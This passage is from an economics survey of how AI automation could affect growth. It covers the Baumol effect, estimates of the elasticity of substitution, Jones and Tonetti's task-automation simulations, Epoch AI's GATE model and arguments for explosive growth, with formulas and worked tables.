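Trapping workers in their industries makes the Baumol effect worse, even though the usual complaint is that people move from fast industries into slow ones. The appendix shows why, using a simple model without input-output links. In the share formula from the two-sector example, the exponent on relative productivity is σ − 1 when workers can move, but it becomes (σ − 1)/σ when nobody can.

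Suppose σ = 0.5 and one industry doubles its productivity relative to another. Relative spending on its output falls by 29% if workers can leave and by half if they can't. If they stay, the industry produces more than people would buy near the old price, so the price falls much further. Workers who leave for a slow industry produce something that buyers value more. Statistics that track only where people work don't capture this gain because they leave out the change in prices.

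The mobility of labour and capital over ten years probably falls somewhere between these extremes. Young people can choose a different career and firms can stop replacing old equipment, but few accountants will retrain as electricians.

International trade gives countries another way to adjust, because they don't have to consume the same mix of products that they make. In *AI Meets Trade*, which uses a 76-country version of the model, Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2026) expect this to weaken the Baumol effect. Trade can't weaken the effect for the world as a whole, though, and many products with slow productivity growth, such as haircuts and nursing care, are hard to import.

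### When uneven gains become costly

Baqaee and Farhi showed how to correct Hulten's rule for larger changes. To a second-order approximation, an industry's contribution is its productivity gain multiplied by the average of its weight before and after the change.

With mobile labour and no input-output links, adding up these corrections gives

loss from uneven gains ≈ ½ × (1 − σ) × variance of industry gains

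where each industry counts in proportion to its spending share. The loss is zero if σ = 1 or if every industry gains equally.

Suppose industries with a quarter of all spending gain 30% over ten years and the rest gain 2%. The average gain is 9%. The fast industries are 21 points above the average and the others are 7 points below it, so the variance is

0.25 × 0.21² + 0.75 × 0.07² = 0.0147

With σ = 0.5, the loss is ½ × 0.5 × 0.0147, or about 0.4 percentage points. Total output therefore rises by about 8.6% instead of 9%. This gap between industries is larger than in most of the OECD scenarios, but the loss is only 4% of the gain.

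If workers can't move, the appendix's equations imply that the loss is larger by a factor of 1/σ. The next table applies the full formulas to the same example, with the gains treated as continuous rates.

| σ | Loss if workers can move | Loss if workers can't move |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.07 points | 0.08 points |
| 0.5 | 0.4 points | 0.7 points |
| 0.1 | 0.6 points | 4.1 points |

Only the bottom right cell shows a serious loss, which matches the finding that the Baumol effect needs both rigid demand and workers who can't change industries. The same formula roughly reproduces the fourth OECD scenario. If the favoured industries account for a quarter of spending and half of their tasks are exposed, they gain about 20% and the rest gain a little under 2%. With σ = 0.1 and no movement of workers between industries, the Baumol effect removes a third of the average gain.

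The loss grows with the square of the gap between industries, while the average gain grows in proportion to the gap. Doubling the gap in the example from 28 to 56 points, with σ = 0.5 and mobile workers, raises the average gain from 9% to 16% but nearly quadruples the loss, to 1.4 points. So the Baumol effect can be minor in a model where AI makes office workers somewhat faster and dominant in one where software improves a hundredfold.

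The approximation fails for gaps that large. With these spending shares and σ = 0.5, it implies that once the fast industries' productivity relative to the others has risen about 14-fold, further progress reduces total output. That is impossible, since nobody has to use the extra productivity. In the two-sector example, relative productivity rose 49-fold in ten years, so that case requires the full formula.

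Links between industries also matter. *AI Meets Trade* sets the elasticity of substitution (σ) at 0.6 between an industry's own labour and capital and the inputs it buys, and at only 0.05 to 0.2 among those inputs. A factory can't make up for expensive steel by buying more cheap legal advice, so uneven progress among its suppliers reduces the overall gains more than a formula that considers only final buyers implies.

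### Evidence on σ between consumption sectors

Estimates of σ between broad sectors depend on what counts as a sector's product. *Two Perspectives on Preferences and Structural Transformation* (Herrendorf, Rogerson and Valentinyi, 2013) estimates σ from US spending on agriculture, manufacturing and services since 1947. The estimate is about 0.85 for the final products that households buy, but close to zero when each purchase is traced back to the industries that contributed to it.

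The first method counts a restaurant meal entirely as a service, while the second divides it among farming, food processing and services. Diners can easily switch between eating out and buying groceries, but a restaurant can't make up for less food by hiring more waiters.

In *Structural Change With Long-Run Income and Price Effects*, Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri (2021) separated the effect of prices from the tendency of richer people to buy more services, and found a σ of around 0.5 across countries. Nordhaus's tests on household spending also pointed to a value below one.

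The OECD model tracks purchased inputs separately, so the higher estimates of σ suit its final buyers. *AI Meets Trade* uses a σ of exactly one for consumers. A lower value suits a two-sector model without input-output links. If σ were 0 and workers could move, the loss in the 30% and 2% example would be about 0.7 points, still less than a tenth of the gain.

Filippucci and colleagues report that TFP in US computer and electronics manufacturing rose by around 800% between 1995 and 2007, while the industry's share of value added fell from 2.2% to 1.7%. If its productivity rose ninefold relative to other industries, the share formula gives another estimate of σ, about 0.88. Production also moved to Asia in those years, which would have reduced the US share at any σ, while new uses for electronics tended to raise that share.

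An average σ may be misleading for the industries that AI affects most. Filippucci and colleagues suggest that demand could be especially rigid in legal services and accounting. Most people need only one tax return a year, even if the price falls. Demand for software may be less rigid, since cheaper programming makes many small projects worthwhile.

### Older AI systems in the estimates

The experiments behind the 30% task gain ran from 2020 to 2023. The customer service study began before ChatGPT existed, and one of the coding trials used GitHub Copilot in mid-2022, when it mainly completed lines and short functions. The exposure ratings also assume 2023 language models. The March 2026 study of trade still uses the 30% gain and these ratings, but it adds a fast case in which adoption reaches 60% in leading countries, as mobile phone adoption did. In official surveys, the share of businesses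 using AI grew by about half between 2024 and 2025 in both the EU and the United States, which is consistent with the fast case.

These inputs are probably too low for current AI, at least in software. The gap between the eightfold rise in code at Anthropic and 30% is very large, even if much of the added code is unimportant and few firms are as well placed to use AI. Filippucci and colleagues call the 30% relatively conservative and note that gains could rise as models improve.

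Some evidence suggests smaller gains. *AI Meets Trade* cites a finding that few firms have moved from trying out AI to large productivity gains. Experiments also tend to use tasks that suit AI. A firm that writes contracts twice as fast with AI may still have to wait for the other side's lawyers.

Larger task gains would raise both the total output gain and the loss from unevenness. If AI made exposed tasks three times as fast, an industry with 80% of tasks exposed and 60% adoption would roughly double its TFP in ten years. If industries with a quarter of spending double their TFP and the rest raise theirs by 2%, output rises by 21% with σ = 1. With σ = 0.5, it rises by 18% if workers can move between industries and by 16% if they can't. The Baumol effect then removes between an eighth and a quarter of the gain, but output still rises about twice as much as in the example with 30%.

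## Jones and Tonetti: automating software in an economy of complementary tasks

In the OECD estimates, AI makes each exposed task 30% more productive. In *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), Stanford economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti instead calculate what the economy would gain if AI made software infinitely productive. They also estimate how much past US growth came from automation and use that estimate to simulate the coming decades.

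Jones and Tonetti revised their numbers repeatedly during 2026, partly because they kept lowering the elasticity of substitution (σ) between tasks. They used 0.5 in January and 0.3 in the 29 March version. By July they used 0.2, according to Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post that disputes their forecasts. The National Bureau of Economic Research published the latest version on 23 November.

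### What free software would add

Suppose AI makes some tasks infinitely productive and leaves all others unchanged. Jones and Tonetti put the tasks into two groups and combine them as complements:

Y^(−k) = a₁ × X₁^(−k) + a₂ × X₂^(−k), where k = (1 − σ)/σ

Here Y is total output, X₁ is the output of the tasks AI improves, X₂ is the output of the other tasks, and a₁ and a₂ are constants. In a competitive economy, each group of tasks has a share of total costs equal to its term's share of the right-hand side. If the tasks AI improves have a cost share of s, the term for the other tasks makes up 1 − s of that side.

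As X₁ grows without limit, its term shrinks to zero because the exponent is negative. The right-hand side falls to 1 − s times its old value, and solving for Y gives

new output ÷ old output = (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Software accounts for about 2% of US GDP. With σ = 0.5, the exponent is one, and infinitely productive software raises output by about 2%. With σ = 0.3, it raises output by only 0.9%.

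Jones and Tonetti also consider a much larger group of tasks, all cognitive work. About two thirds of GDP goes to labour, and they assume that half of this goes to cognitive work, so s is one third. With σ = 0.3, infinitely productive AI in all these tasks raises output by 19% (the March version gives 18%).

The formula understates these gains in one respect, because it holds the output of the other tasks fixed. In effect, it treats programmers whose work AI now does for free as idle, when they could find other jobs. Jones and Tonetti do not adjust for this. AI's tasks used a fraction s of the economy's resources, so moving all of those resources to the other tasks multiplies output by a further 1/(1 − s). The total exponent on 1/(1 − s) becomes 1/(1 − σ), the same as in Benjamin Jones's limit for a single research field.

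| σ | Software, freed resources idle | Software, freed resources move | Cognitive work, freed resources idle | Cognitive work, freed resources move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5% | 2.6% | 11% | 66% |
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 2.9% | 19% | 78% |
| 0.5 | 2.0% | 4.1% | 50% | 125% |
| 0.75 | 6.2% | 8.4% | 238% | 406% |

Letting people change jobs roughly doubles the gain from automating software at σ = 0.5, but only to about 4%. For cognitive work at σ = 0.3, it raises the gain from 19% to 78%.

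The 78% figure assumes that the freed resources spread evenly over all the remaining tasks, including those that machines do. If everyone who loses a cognitive job moves into manual work and does it as well as the people already there, the number of manual workers doubles without a matching increase in machines, and output rises by 48%. If the economy then invests until it has as many machines relative to output as before, output ends up 2.7 times as high. This is an upper estimate, because few accountants would be as good at electrical work as existing electricians, but it shows how much the output gain depends on what happens to displaced workers.

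Complementary tasks also make failures costly. Neely (2026), in *Automation gains are bounded. Automation failures are not*, quotes a calculation by Jones and Tonetti for tasks worth 1% of GDP. Output rises by less than 1% if those tasks become ten times as productive, but immediately falls by 68% if they become a tenth as productive. Neely compares this fall with a faulty router in Arkansas that grounded flights across the United States in November 2026.

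The 68% fall matches the formula with σ = 0.2 and nobody changing jobs. With σ = 0.5, the fall would be 8%. Even with σ = 0.2, it would be about 6% if people and machines could move to the failing tasks. Calculations without any adjustment suit sudden failures better than gains from better software, because an economy has years to adjust to better software but no time to adjust to a sudden failure.

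### Automation and past growth

In the model that Jones and Tonetti apply to US history, either a person or a machine can do any task, and firms use whichever is cheaper. Productivity grows when machines get better at their tasks, when people get better at theirs, or when something else raises output across all tasks. TFP growth is then

TFP growth = people's improvement + other improvement + capital's share of income × (machines' improvement − people's improvement)

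Replacing a person with a machine adds nothing by itself, because a firm switches when both cost the same. A farm that replaces its hand threshers with an equally expensive machine is no better off that year. It gains later, as the machine gets better or cheaper much faster than the hand threshers would have.

Nobody measures how much machines improve at each task, so Jones and Tonetti infer it. When machines take over some tasks, workers concentrate on the rest, which raises a measure of labour productivity by x/(1 − σ) a year, where x is the automation rate, the fraction of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. This measure grew 2.3% a year in US private business from 1950 to 2023. With x at 1.7% and σ at 0.3, automation alone would raise it by 2.4% a year, slightly more than the actual growth.

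That leaves about −0.1% a year for people's improvement and everything else combined. To account for TFP growth of 1.2% a year, machines must have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. (The official data already adjust for education, so "people's improvement" excludes the effect of more schooling.)

This is a minimum because Jones and Tonetti assume that newly automated tasks use at least as much labour as the average remaining task. They defend this assumption with Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks people find hard, such as arithmetic, tend to be easy for machines, while tasks people find easy, such as walking, tend to be hard for machines.

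The table gives their March results for all private business and five industries. For the last column, they calculated how much TFP growth each would have lost if machines had kept improving but never taken over new tasks.

| Sector | Period | TFP growth per year | Automation rate per year | Machines' lead over people, points per year | TFP growth lost without new automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
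| All private business | 1950–2023 | 1.2% | 1.7% | 3.6 | 87% |
| Agriculture | 1950–2021 | 3.3% | 2.0% | 3.2 | 28% |
| Computers and electronics | 1987–2017 | 12.8% | 4.2% | 9.5 | 20% |
| Motor vehicles | 1987–2017 | 1.7% | 2.4% | 5.5 | 57% |
| Retail trade | 1987–2017 | 1.7% | 1.6% | 8.5 | 50% |
| Software and publishing | 1987–2017 | 1.8% | 3.2% | 3.8 | 50% |

Without new automation, the Baumol effect would have shrunk the share of income going to machines almost to zero by 2023, instead of the actual 42%. Further improvements to the same machines would then have added almost nothing to growth. The loss is larger for private business than for any single industry, mainly because the private business calculation starts 37 years earlier than most of the others. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk by the two economists, attributes around half of past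 growth to automation.

Software had unremarkable TFP growth in this period, even though machines took over its tasks nearly twice as fast as in the economy as a whole. Computer hardware had the fastest TFP growth, so Jones and Tonetti use it as their model of very fast progress.

### Dating automation with ChatGPT

The automation rates are ChatGPT's estimates. Jones and Tonetti considered hiring research assistants to read the history of each industry, but decided that ChatGPT's Deep Research tool could do the job. They asked it to list 100 to 150 essential tasks for each sector and estimate how much of each task machines did in each decade. By these estimates, machines did 33% of the tasks in private business in 1950, 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023.

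In January, Jones and Tonetti called this method the key weak link in their results and warned that better data could change those results. In their slides from that month, they mention Google's Gemini as a second source. They also plan to repeat the exercise many times to see how much the answers vary.

The March version tests how much the results for private business depend on σ and on the automation rate.

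| Assumption | Machines' lead over people, points per year | TFP growth lost without new automation |
|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.1 | 2.2 | 57% |
| σ = 0.3 | 3.6 | 87% |
| σ = 0.5 | 6.2 | 134% |
| σ = 0.3, automation rate halved | 0.1 | No figure given |

A loss of 134% means that TFP would have fallen without new automation. The conclusion that automation mattered a great deal therefore holds for every σ in the table, but it fails if ChatGPT's automation rate is twice the true one. With machines improving only 0.1 points faster than people, the lost growth would be at most about 5% of the total. Because these are minimum estimates, a low figure would mean only that the method no longer shows automation was important, not that automation was unimportant.

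The instructions to ChatGPT could have pushed the rate up. ChatGPT was told to list tasks that existed in both 1950 and the present, and not to neglect tasks that are now fully mechanised. The list therefore leaves out human work that appeared after 1950, such as repairing computers, so the true share of tasks that people still do may be higher than 19%.

### Simulating the future

For the simulations, Jones and Tonetti add an idea production function. With their parameter values, it is

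growth rate of Q = q × R × Q^(−3)

where Q is the stock of ideas, R is research spending and q is a constant. This is the same equation as in the first section, with β = 3, except that research uses final output instead of researchers. The economy spends a fixed fraction of its output on research and invests another 20% in machines.

Ideas make machines better at every task, and people slightly better:

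machines' productivity at task i = Q^θ × f(i)

people's productivity at every task = Q^0.5

The function f is smaller for tasks that are harder to automate, and θ determines how much machines gain from new ideas. Firms automate a task once a machine can do it more cheaply than a worker, so the pace of automation depends on research and wages. Better machines raise output, some of the extra output pays for research, and the new ideas improve machines again.

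Jones and Tonetti run the model with two values of θ. At 4.13, machines improve as they did in private business as a whole. At 9.96, all machines improve as quickly as those in the computer industry. The table shows the March results.

| | Machines improve as in all private business | All machines improve as in the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' lead over people at the start | 3.6 points a year | 9.5 points a year |
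| Growth in income per person at the start | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Later growth | About 2.5% in 2075 | Nearly 10% in 2040 |
| Income compared with steady 2% growth | 13% higher in 2060 | About 2.4 times as high in 2040 |
| Infinite income | Not in the baseline | Before 2060, unless some tasks always need people |
| Index of increasing returns | 0.95 | 2.06 |

In the baseline, people's share of tasks shrinks towards zero without ever reaching it. Jones and Tonetti also try a version where machines eventually do everything and another where people always keep 3% of tasks. If people keep 3%, growth eventually falls to about 0.5% a year, the rate at which people improve. In the private business run, the three versions are indistinguishable for 75 years, so whether machines can ever do the last few tasks hardly affects growth this century but has a large effect afterwards.

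The dates in the computer run are misleading because the simulation starts in 2020 with growth at twice its actual rate. The years are better counted from whenever machines everywhere begin to improve as fast as computers. Growth passes 6% after ten years and approaches 10% after twenty, and income becomes infinite after a little under forty.

The index in the last row shows whether growth can feed on itself. It is the percentage by which income per person eventually rises when total output, and therefore research spending, rises by 1%:

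Φ = ⅓ × (0.5 + capital's share ÷ labour's share × θ)

The ⅓ is the returns to research (r), since β is 3. Capital's long-run share is about 36%, which gives 0.95 for the first run and 2.06 for the second.

If Φ is above one, each round of the feedback is larger than the last, and growth explodes even with a constant population. If Φ is below one, growth settles at Φ/(1 − Φ) times population growth. With Φ at 0.95 and a population growing 1% a year, long-run growth is 19% a year, but the economy approaches this rate so slowly that it is still growing at only about 2.5% in 2075.

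The first run is very close to the threshold. With θ at 4.13, the index reaches one when capital's share is just under 38%, and Jones and Tonetti's own data put the share at 42% in 2023. (The March version prints a value for one parameter of f that would imply a long-run share of 41% and an index of 1.1. The published index requires the value printed for the neighbouring parameter, so the two are probably the wrong way round.)

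Crossing the threshold has little effect on the next few decades. In the January version, with σ = 0.5, the index was 1.40 and growth eventually exploded, yet income in 2060 was only 19% above the steady path, compared with 13% in the March version. In slides from May, Charles Jones put the figure at 15%, with growth in the computer run reaching 13% in 2040. The slow start has therefore changed less across revisions than the prediction about whether growth explodes.

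### The value of breadth

In the computer industry, machines have had a 9.5-point lead over people for thirty years, yet US income per person kept growing at about 2% a year. In the second run, machines have the same lead in every industry, and growth approaches 10% within two decades. By contrast, making software infinitely productive would raise output only once, by a few percent. Charles Jones concludes that growth cannot speed up much until machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links.

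The second run is therefore a poor guide to an economy where AI speeds up software and little else. For its results to hold, tractors, scanners, power stations and building equipment would have to improve as quickly as computers have. The run shows what fast progress could do if it spread everywhere, but not how it would spread.

Neither run measures the effect of uneven AI acceleration across research fields, because the model has no separate fields. A single stock of ideas improves every machine at the same rate. The model therefore can't represent software research becoming ten times as fast while drug research stays the same, or better software helping chemists.

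In the model, research also uses the same mix of goods and tasks as the rest of the economy, so software that raises total output by 4% raises research effort by 4%. A real laboratory that designs molecules on computers might gain much more, while one that spends most of its budget on clinical trials might gain less.

### The choice of σ

Jones and Tonetti base σ on estimates of how easily firms replace workers with machines. A review of many such studies finds an average of 0.3, while two recent papers find 0.4–0.5 and 0.5–0.7. Jones and Tonetti argue that these figures are upper limits for σ between tasks. When machines get cheaper, firms buy more of them for the tasks they already do and also give them new tasks. The estimates include both responses, but σ covers only the first.

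This argument is sound if the estimates are accurate. Jones and Tonetti's other evidence is that information technology's share of income fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. By the earlier calculation for computing, such a small fall suggests a σ of 0.8 or 0.9, unless new uses for computers held the share up. Kwa's estimate of at least 0.5 for research tasks at Anthropic is also higher than the March value.

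Jones and Tonetti give a shortcut for the index that shows how much depends on this choice:

Φ ≈ (people's improvement + x/(1 − σ)) ÷ growth of total output

They set people's improvement at 0.5% a year and total growth at 3%. The table applies the shortcut to other values of σ and to an automation rate half as high as ChatGPT's.

| σ | Half the rate for private business (x = 0.85%) | Rate for private business (x = 1.7%) | Rate for computers (x = 4%) |
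|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.52 | 0.88 | 1.83 |
| 0.3 | 0.57 | 0.98 | 2.07 |
| 0.5 | 0.73 | 1.30 | 2.83 |
| 0.75 | 1.30 | 2.43 | 5.50 |

If all machines improve like computers, growth explodes at every σ in the table. If they improve as they did in private business, whether growth explodes depends on σ. With σ = 0.3 and half of ChatGPT's automation rate, the index is 0.57, and growth slows to about 1.3% a year in the long run.

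A higher σ also implies that machines improved faster in the past, because the data fix TFP growth and the automation rate. Critics who want a higher σ for the future therefore can't combine it with the slower machine improvement that Jones and Tonetti infer from a lower σ.

### New goods and new tasks

The model includes only tasks that already existed in 1950, so it leaves out many of the things people now do with software. Cheap software might also lead to products nobody has thought of yet, and a calculation based on software's current 2% share of GDP could miss most of their value.

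Jones and Tonetti reply that many things that seem new are new ways of doing old tasks. Farmers once tilled the soil by hand, then with an ox and a plough, and now with a tractor guided by satellite. In the model, each new method raises productivity at tilling. They also point out that adding an entirely new task could reduce output when tasks are complements, because the new task could also hold up production.

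The reply works for many uses of software, but it changes what the 2% means. Suppose a phone app replaces a visit to a doctor for a skin check. Software has then taken over an old task, and its potential share of costs has grown. If software could eventually do tasks worth 10% of GDP, making them free would add about 16% to output with σ = 0.3 and workers free to move, compared with 3% for today's software. Someone who expects many new uses for software may therefore agree with Jones and Tonetti about σ and still expect a much larger gain.

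The assumption of complementarity is less convincing for products that satisfy new wants. If people would give up restaurant meals for better video games, σ between finished products could be above one even though the tasks behind each product are complements. Spending would then move towards whatever AI makes cheap. Jones and Tonetti explored adding a layer to the model in which inventors create new goods that need new tasks. They report that this complicated the model considerably but gave many of the same predictions, and they leave it for future research.

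The predictions may be similar partly because new products need old inputs. A video game needs a console, electricity and a delivery driver, so slow tasks still limit how cheap it can become. Information technology's share of GDP has also never risen sharply, even as people have found new uses for computers.

New tasks can also give people more work, as in Bronwyn Hall's example of particle physics. A fixed list of tasks also leaves out such tasks, and in this case the omission makes the forecasts too optimistic.

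### Automation faster than in the past

Many people who work on AI think economic change happens far too slowly in the simulations. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) attributes most of the disagreement between economists and AI developers to the importance economists give to weak links.

Bayesian Investor thinks the disagreement is about the speed of automation. The post predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, mainly because general-purpose robots will match people at most kinds of work by about 2030. Past automation took over one task at a time, but a system that learns many tasks at once could take over many together. Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show such a change.

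ChatGPT estimated that people still did about 19% of tasks in 2023. That share would fall to 14% by 2040 at the historical rate of automation for private business, and to a little under 10% at the computer industry's rate. For it to fall to 1% by 2040, machines would have to take over about 17% of the remaining tasks every year, which is ten times the historical rate for private business and four times the computer industry's rate. Jones and Tonetti regard their two simulations as extremes and expect the truth to lie between them, but this scenario is well beyond the faster one.

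Jones and Tonetti give reasons to expect that people will keep doing some tasks for several decades, such as looking after a confused patient with dementia at night, rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten class. Jones adds that self-driving cars are still spreading more than twenty years after robot cars completed a desert race in 2005. Bayesian Investor expects machines to outperform people by about 2030 at whichever of these tasks growth requires, and thinks the others may not matter. For example, a robot factory can run without kindergarten teachers, though the families who buy its products need them.

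Better robots would settle much of this argument. Progress in AI since 2023 suggests that cognitive work will be automated faster than the historical rate, but there is less evidence that physical work will be. Automation at 17% a year would also require huge investment. In the numerical example from Aghion and colleagues, machines become the scarce input once firms automate more than 8% of the remaining tasks each year. Better machines would raise that limit but would still take investment to build.

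Bayesian Investor also argues that σ stops mattering once people no longer do the slowest tasks. This is roughly right in Jones and Tonetti's model, because all machines in it improve at the same rate. But in a real economy some machines improve much more slowly than others, and a robot workforce could still run short of electricity or factory space. Bayesian Investor expects such limits, including energy, after 2030.

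Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, accept that AI's abilities are growing explosively but consider economic growth above 10% extremely unlikely within 10 to 15 years. They think 4–5% is more reasonable. In the March run, even computer-like progress in every industry takes about twenty years to bring growth close to 10%, so reaching double digits by the mid-2030s would require machines to take over tasks faster than they ever did in the computer industry.

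## GATE and other computational simulations

In *GATE*, which the research organisation Epoch AI released in March 2025, growth accelerates much sooner than in Jones and Tonetti's simulations and passes 20% a year within a few years. Both models treat tasks as complements, but in *GATE* the speed of automation depends on the world's purchases of computing power, which are enormous in the model.

### From investment to automation

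The simulation starts in 2025 with world output of $110 trillion. Each year, a planner who can foresee the future divides output among consumption, ordinary capital, AI chips, chip research and AI software research. The planner aims to make people as well off as possible in the long run.

Better chip designs give more computing power per dollar only on new chips, while better software makes every existing chip more useful at once. "Effective compute" is the world's computing power multiplied by the efficiency of its software. At the default settings, installing as much computing power in one year as the world already has costs ten times as much per unit as expanding slowly.

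Some of this effective compute trains AI systems, and the rest runs them. AI can do 10% of work tasks at the start, and once training runs pass a threshold, each tenfold increase in training compute adds roughly 15 percentage points until AI can do every task. Full automation requires about 60 billion times the effective compute of the largest initial training run, although running a model for longer can make up for a factor of about 300. This requirement is little more than a guess, and users can set it anywhere within a range that spans a factor of 100 million.

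The chips that run AI supply "digital workers". A worker for the hardest tasks needs a billion times as much computing power as one for the easiest. By the model's figures, all the computing power available for running AI at the start could supply only about 10,000 workers for the hardest tasks.

Human and digital workers then produce output together with ordinary capital:

output = A × (combined labour tasks)^0.65 × (capital)^0.35

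Here A is total factor productivity, and the elasticity of substitution between labour tasks, σ, is about 0.61. Higher output funds more chips and computing research, which automate more tasks.

### Research inside and outside computing

Chips and AI software each have an idea production function like the one in the first section, with research spending as the input. Returns to research (r) are 5.2 for chips and 1.25 for software when research effort is measured in labour. The technical paper assumes that 1% more spending buys about 0.35% more effective labour, so the returns to spending are about 1.8 and 0.44. Progress also slows as efficiency approaches a ceiling of 100,000 times today's level for chips and 10,000 times for software.

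The model includes no other research. TFP stays constant, so AI can't speed up the search for drugs, batteries or manufacturing methods, and the model also omits the ordinary progress of those fields. Epoch's researchers say this may make their growth estimates much too low. They held TFP constant partly because letting it respond to AI would often lead to unbounded consumption, which their method of finding the planner's best choices can't easily handle. The linked-sector model of Davidson and colleagues simplifies this structure and does include research outside computing.

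AI also helps computing research only indirectly, by making the world richer so that the planner can spend more on research. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, point out that for software to improve by several orders of magnitude within a year, the whole economy would have to grow by more than 1,000% a year. The model therefore can't show AI making software research ten times as fast while the rest of the economy continues as before. A user can make software research more productive by changing a setting, but that simply assumes the acceleration.

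### The default growth path

At GATE's default settings, world output grows 23% in 2027. Growth can exceed 20% when AI has automated only 30% of tasks, and it passes 30% when AI has automated 50–70% of them. Epoch's researchers call growth above 30% a year "explosive", which is a weaker condition than output becoming infinite at a finite date.

Potlogea and Ho consider the 2027 figure extremely unlikely, so they added three obstacles to the model: AI developers capture only part of the value of their research, investors think there is a 50% chance that AI will never do more than 30% of tasks, and workers who lose their tasks never move to others. With all three, growth is still 12% a year when AI has automated 40% of tasks, and growth passes 30% a year only around full automation.

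The investment behind these results is far higher than actual investment. The planner spends $25 trillion on AI in 2025, while the model's estimate of actual initial spending on computing is $200 billion. The first two obstacles lower AI investment only from 24% of world output to about 15%. Potlogea and Ho take this gap partly as evidence that the world invests too little in AI, but they acknowledge that investors may be considering something the model omits. One possibility is the need for robots, because *GATE* lets software do physical work without extra equipment.

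The timing of growth depends heavily on this investment. Suppose AI's share of tasks rises from 10% to 30%, AI has enough computing power for those tasks, and displaced workers move to the others. With σ = 0.61, output eventually rises by about 90%. For this alone to produce growth of 20% a year, the economy would have to automate the additional tasks in three and a half years. At the past rate of 1.7% a year that Jones and Tonetti estimate, automating them would take about fifteen years and add roughly 4 percentage points to annual growth. Inferring a growth rate from the share of automated tasks therefore requires knowing how quickly that share is rising.

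### Tasks that resist automation

In GATE's default settings, AI can eventually do every task. According to Epoch AI's documentation, the results before full automation are similar if some tasks always need people, as long as the automatable share is large enough. The table shows the highest output possible when some tasks always need people, as a multiple of starting output. It assumes that AI does unlimited work on the other tasks, displaced workers move freely and capital grows in proportion.

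| Share of tasks people keep | σ = 0.61 (default) | σ = 0.33 | σ = 0.17 (lowest allowed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1.9 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| 50% | 4.4 | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| 20% | 46 | 9.5 | 6.1 |
| 5% | about 1,500 | 76 | 32 |

If people keep 20% of tasks and the economy reaches its limit in ten years, growth averages about 46% a year with σ = 0.61 and 20% with σ = 0.17. If it takes forty years, the averages are 10% and 5%. This fits Potlogea and Ho's finding that much stronger complementarity usually does not prevent a large acceleration in the first five years, because automation in their runs is so fast.

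Because the model holds TFP constant, once output reaches any of these limits it can grow only as fast as the population, which the model sets at 0.25% a year. If research continued in other fields, the remaining human tasks could still become more productive.

The economist Ben Golub, who reviewed the model for Epoch AI and praised it overall, warns that many of its qualitative predictions might not hold if σ changed over time or differed greatly across the economy. Golub also notes that AI may create new human tasks, such as taking part in trials of AI-developed drugs. If these tasks became a large part of drug research, the share of work that needs people could rise there while it fell in software.

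### Land and other fixed inputs

The full production equation can include an input that nobody can make more of, such as land:

output = A × (labour tasks)^(0.65 − μ) × (capital)^0.35 × (land)^μ

The default for μ is zero, which removes land, and users can raise it to 0.3. After full automation, increasing both digital workers and capital a hundredfold would raise output 100-fold with μ = 0, 63-fold with μ = 0.1 and 25-fold with μ = 0.3.

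Even the last case is fairly mild, because this equation sets σ between land and other inputs at one, so more machines can always partly make up for scarce land. If that σ were 0.5 and land initially earned 5% of income, output could never exceed 20 times its starting level, however many digital workers there were.

### A single final good

The model has only one product, which can be used as food, housing or chips. The paper introducing it lists as a limitation that the model leaves out complementarity between easily automated goods and other goods, and says that including it might strengthen the Baumol effect. With only one product, the model can't show spending shifting from software towards hospital care, as happens in the two-sector example from the first section.

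The model does have a Baumol effect between tasks, though, and adding more products would not necessarily slow growth much further. The OECD section's estimate of σ from household purchases is about 0.85, so people may substitute between finished products more easily than firms substitute between tasks. Separate products would add a severe bottleneck if σ between them were much lower than 0.61, as it seems to be when economists estimate it by tracing purchases back to the industries that contributed to them.

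Having only one good in the model matters more for investment. It lets the economy turn a trillion dollars' worth of automated legal advice into a trillion dollars' worth of chips, apart from the extra cost of expanding quickly. In reality, a boom in office services doesn't supply the factories, machine tools and power stations needed to make and run chips. If manufacturing and energy lagged, chips and electricity would become expensive compared with the services AI provides, and the feedback from output to computing power would weaken.

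### The argument that bottlenecks may not prevent explosive growth

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), two of the model's designers, had already defended the possibility of very fast growth in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*. They estimate about a 50% chance of widespread automation followed by growth above 30% a year by the end of the century. They give three arguments.

The first is that if AI can replace workers, an economy can expand its workforce by investing, as it already does with machines. Suppose doubling all of these inputs multiplies output by 2^β. Growth then keeps accelerating if

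r + β > 1

where r is the returns to research for economy-wide TFP. With r = 0.32, β needs to exceed only 0.68, and economists usually expect it to be close to one.

The argument depends on research outside computing. If TFP elsewhere doesn't respond to extra research, r is effectively zero, and growth can keep accelerating indefinitely only if β exceeds one. That is unlikely, because doubling every worker, machine and building should roughly double output. Faster computing research alone would then make digital workers cheaper without sustaining the acceleration.

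Their second argument needs no research at all, only cheap digital workers. In a simple model with US data and negligible wear on machines, long-run growth exceeds 30% a year if the economy saves at least this share of its output:

(cost of a digital worker ÷ $150,000)^0.7

Erdil and Besiroglu estimate the cost at about $15,000, based mostly on the price of chips and a rough estimate of how much computing the human brain does. At that cost, the required savings rate is 20%, which many countries have reached. If the brain does ten times as much computing, growth this fast looks unlikely at the chip prices they use, but those prices keep falling.

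The $15,000 doesn't include a robot body. The paper mentions industrial robots at around $100,000 each and says it is hard to predict how much robots would add to the cost. If every digital worker needed one, the required savings rate would rise to 83%, or 75% if computing were free. If one robot could do the work of three people, the rate would be 45%, or 35% with free computing. Many digital workers would need no body, so these figures are too pessimistic for the economy as a whole. For physical work, though, cheaper robots would help much more than cheaper computing, and making robots cheaper depends on progress in manufacturing.

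The third argument is about the jump in output when AI takes over many tasks within a short time. If people keep a fraction f of tasks and AI does unlimited work on the rest, output rises by a factor of

(1/f)^(1/(1−σ))

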